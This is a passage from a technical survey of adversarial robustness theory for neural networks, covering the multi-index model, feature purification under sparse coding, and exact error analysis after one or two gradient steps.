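Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates of about 14 latent dimensions for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, which make d/k about 56 and 88. For ℓ∞ attacks, however, the high input dimension does not help in this example, because the condition becomes that ε√k is small. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.125 standard deviations, so ε√k is about 0.74. That is too large for the theorem to suggest that the conflict should disappear.

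The structure also does not protect every classifier, since one that uses only the first input coordinate keeps a gap between clean and robust error however large d becomes. But a linear classifier can benefit without knowing W. When φ(t) = t, the training inputs all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. Any component of the learned weight vector orthogonal to this subspace lengthens the vector without improving the fit, so adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget sets it to zero. Javanmard and Mehrabi proved that the gap then vanishes for the trained classifier under the same condition on W. Adversarial training also removes an orthogonal component in the opening example, but here the subspace can be identified from the inputs without labels. The theorem does not guarantee that either error is small.

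In simulations with 100 input dimensions and 300 examples, the gap for the adversarially trained linear classifier shrank towards zero as d/k grew, including for nonlinear choices of φ. The MNIST experiment used mixtures of low-rank Gaussians fitted to the digits, because the best possible classifier can be computed for such mixtures. That classifier's gap vanished as the rank fell relative to the number of pixels. This supports the theorem on image-like data, but the experiment did not involve an adversarially trained deep network.

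### Feature purification

Standard training gives good features in the multi-index theorem, but Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved in *Feature Purification* that it can also leave a small fragile part in every feature. In their data model, called sparse coding, each input combines only a few (about k) of d orthogonal directions, plus noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients, and the weights are of similar size for all d directions, so every direction matters for some inputs.

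Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 27, and ignore constant factors. A linear classifier for this rule has a weight vector of length √d = 100 and an output of about 1, so a perturbation of length about 0.01 can flip its label. A ReLU network can be more robust because its biases let it ignore small coefficients. Only about 27 directions are then active, and the attacker needs a perturbation of length about 1/√27, or 0.19.

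Standard training finds a network close to this one, but a typical useful neuron learns one direction plus about k/d of each of the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call these small components a dense mixture. The mixture accumulates because each gradient step adds whatever correlates with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all the directions correlates with it. On a clean input, the mixture changes a neuron's input by only about 0.003, since few directions are present, but a perturbation of length 0.19 along the mixture changes it by about 0.05. Over 27 active neurons, these larger changes add up to about 1.4, enough to flip an output of size 1.

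The theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent from random weights. After standard training, its clean accuracy is close to 100%, but its robust accuracy is close to zero for budgets slightly below order 1/√k. Unlimited data and longer training do not help, so the vulnerability is not a form of overfitting. Adversarial training that starts from this network removes the mixtures and brings robust accuracy close to 100% at a range of budgets where the standard network fails, even though it changes the weights by a vanishing fraction of their size.

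Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that no model with frozen tangent features, however it is trained, can have a robust error meaningfully below 50% on such data, even against ℓ∞ perturbations much smaller than those the trained network withstands. This is a strong case for feature learning, but the proof for the trained network assumes fixed output weights, biases that rise on a preset schedule, and a number of examples that is an unspecified power of d.

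The older convolutional network AlexNet and a 34-layer ResNet went through standard training on CIFAR-10, then adversarial training. Most neurons' weights after adversarial training remained close to their values after standard training, and both were far from the random initial values. Perturbations that fooled the standard ResNet looked like dense noise, whereas those that fooled the adversarially trained one looked more like parts of real images.

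The ResNet's reported clean accuracy was above 80% after standard training but only "above 65%" after adversarial training, while its robust accuracy rose from 0% to above 42%. The drop in clean accuracy departs from the theorem, in which purification does not reduce clean accuracy. On photographs, adversarial training presumably also removes components that help classify clean images.

In Loo and colleagues' experiment, adversarially learned features changed only a tiny amount during clean training, but robust accuracy fell by 17 points. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's prediction that even a network that starts with pure features will accumulate dense mixtures under standard training.

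Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues would leave the first layer as standard training made it, while Allen-Zhu and Li locate the weakness in that layer. Which view applies depends largely on the data. In the multi-index model, a good estimate of the relevant directions contains almost nothing else for an attacker to use. In the sparse-coding model, the directions in the fragile mixture all carry information about the label, so a search for relevant directions would not exclude it. Both papers support starting from standard training, and Allen-Zhu and Li report that in practice this works no worse than starting from random weights.

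### Exact theory after one or two gradient steps

The theorems above give guarantees and limits, but not exact error curves like those for linear and random-features models. Exact results for networks that learn features exist in the proportional limit, but only when the first layer is trained very briefly and there is no adversary.

In *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks After One Gradient Step*, Demir and Doğan (2025) derived training and test errors for a network whose first layer takes a single gradient step and whose output weights are then fit by ridge regression on new examples. The step adds a multiple of the same direction to each neuron's weights, so the network can learn only one direction of the target. They proved that, under certain conditions, the network has the same errors as one with a polynomial activation whose degree depends on the learning rate and the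 spread of the data. A random-features network, by contrast, is equivalent to a linear model with noise. Simulations on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, suggest the result can carry over to real data.

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, extended the analysis of the weights to a second step. If the two learning rates grow with the width N as N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below ½, the second step adds α₂/(½ − α₁) directions, rounded down. With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45, it adds two. If the second step uses new examples, the network can learn directions only from targets with a linear part. If it reuses the same examples and the learning rates are suitable, the network can also learn the directions of some targets with no linear part, such as (u·x)³ − 3u·x. This is because the second gradient then contains powers of the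 label, and the cube of this target has a linear part. The network still cannot learn the direction of an even target such as (u·x)² − 1, because every power of it is also even and so has no linear part.

Both papers analyse standard training. For robustness to attack, they refer to Hassani and Javanmard's random-features theory, in which the first layer is not trained. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also list as an open question what a network learns when adversarial training changes all its layers.

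The random-features proof assumes that a perturbation switches few neurons on or off. An exact adversarial theory could not assume this after a large enough gradient step, because the neurons share a direction and moving the input along it can switch many of them at once. The length of the input gradient therefore depends on where the input lies along that direction. The attacker's problem might still reduce to choosing how much of the perturbation budget to use along the few learned directions, with the linear formula giving the effect of the rest. The maximisation would then be over a few variables instead of d, but the formula for the worst-case loss would be more complicated than in the random-features model.
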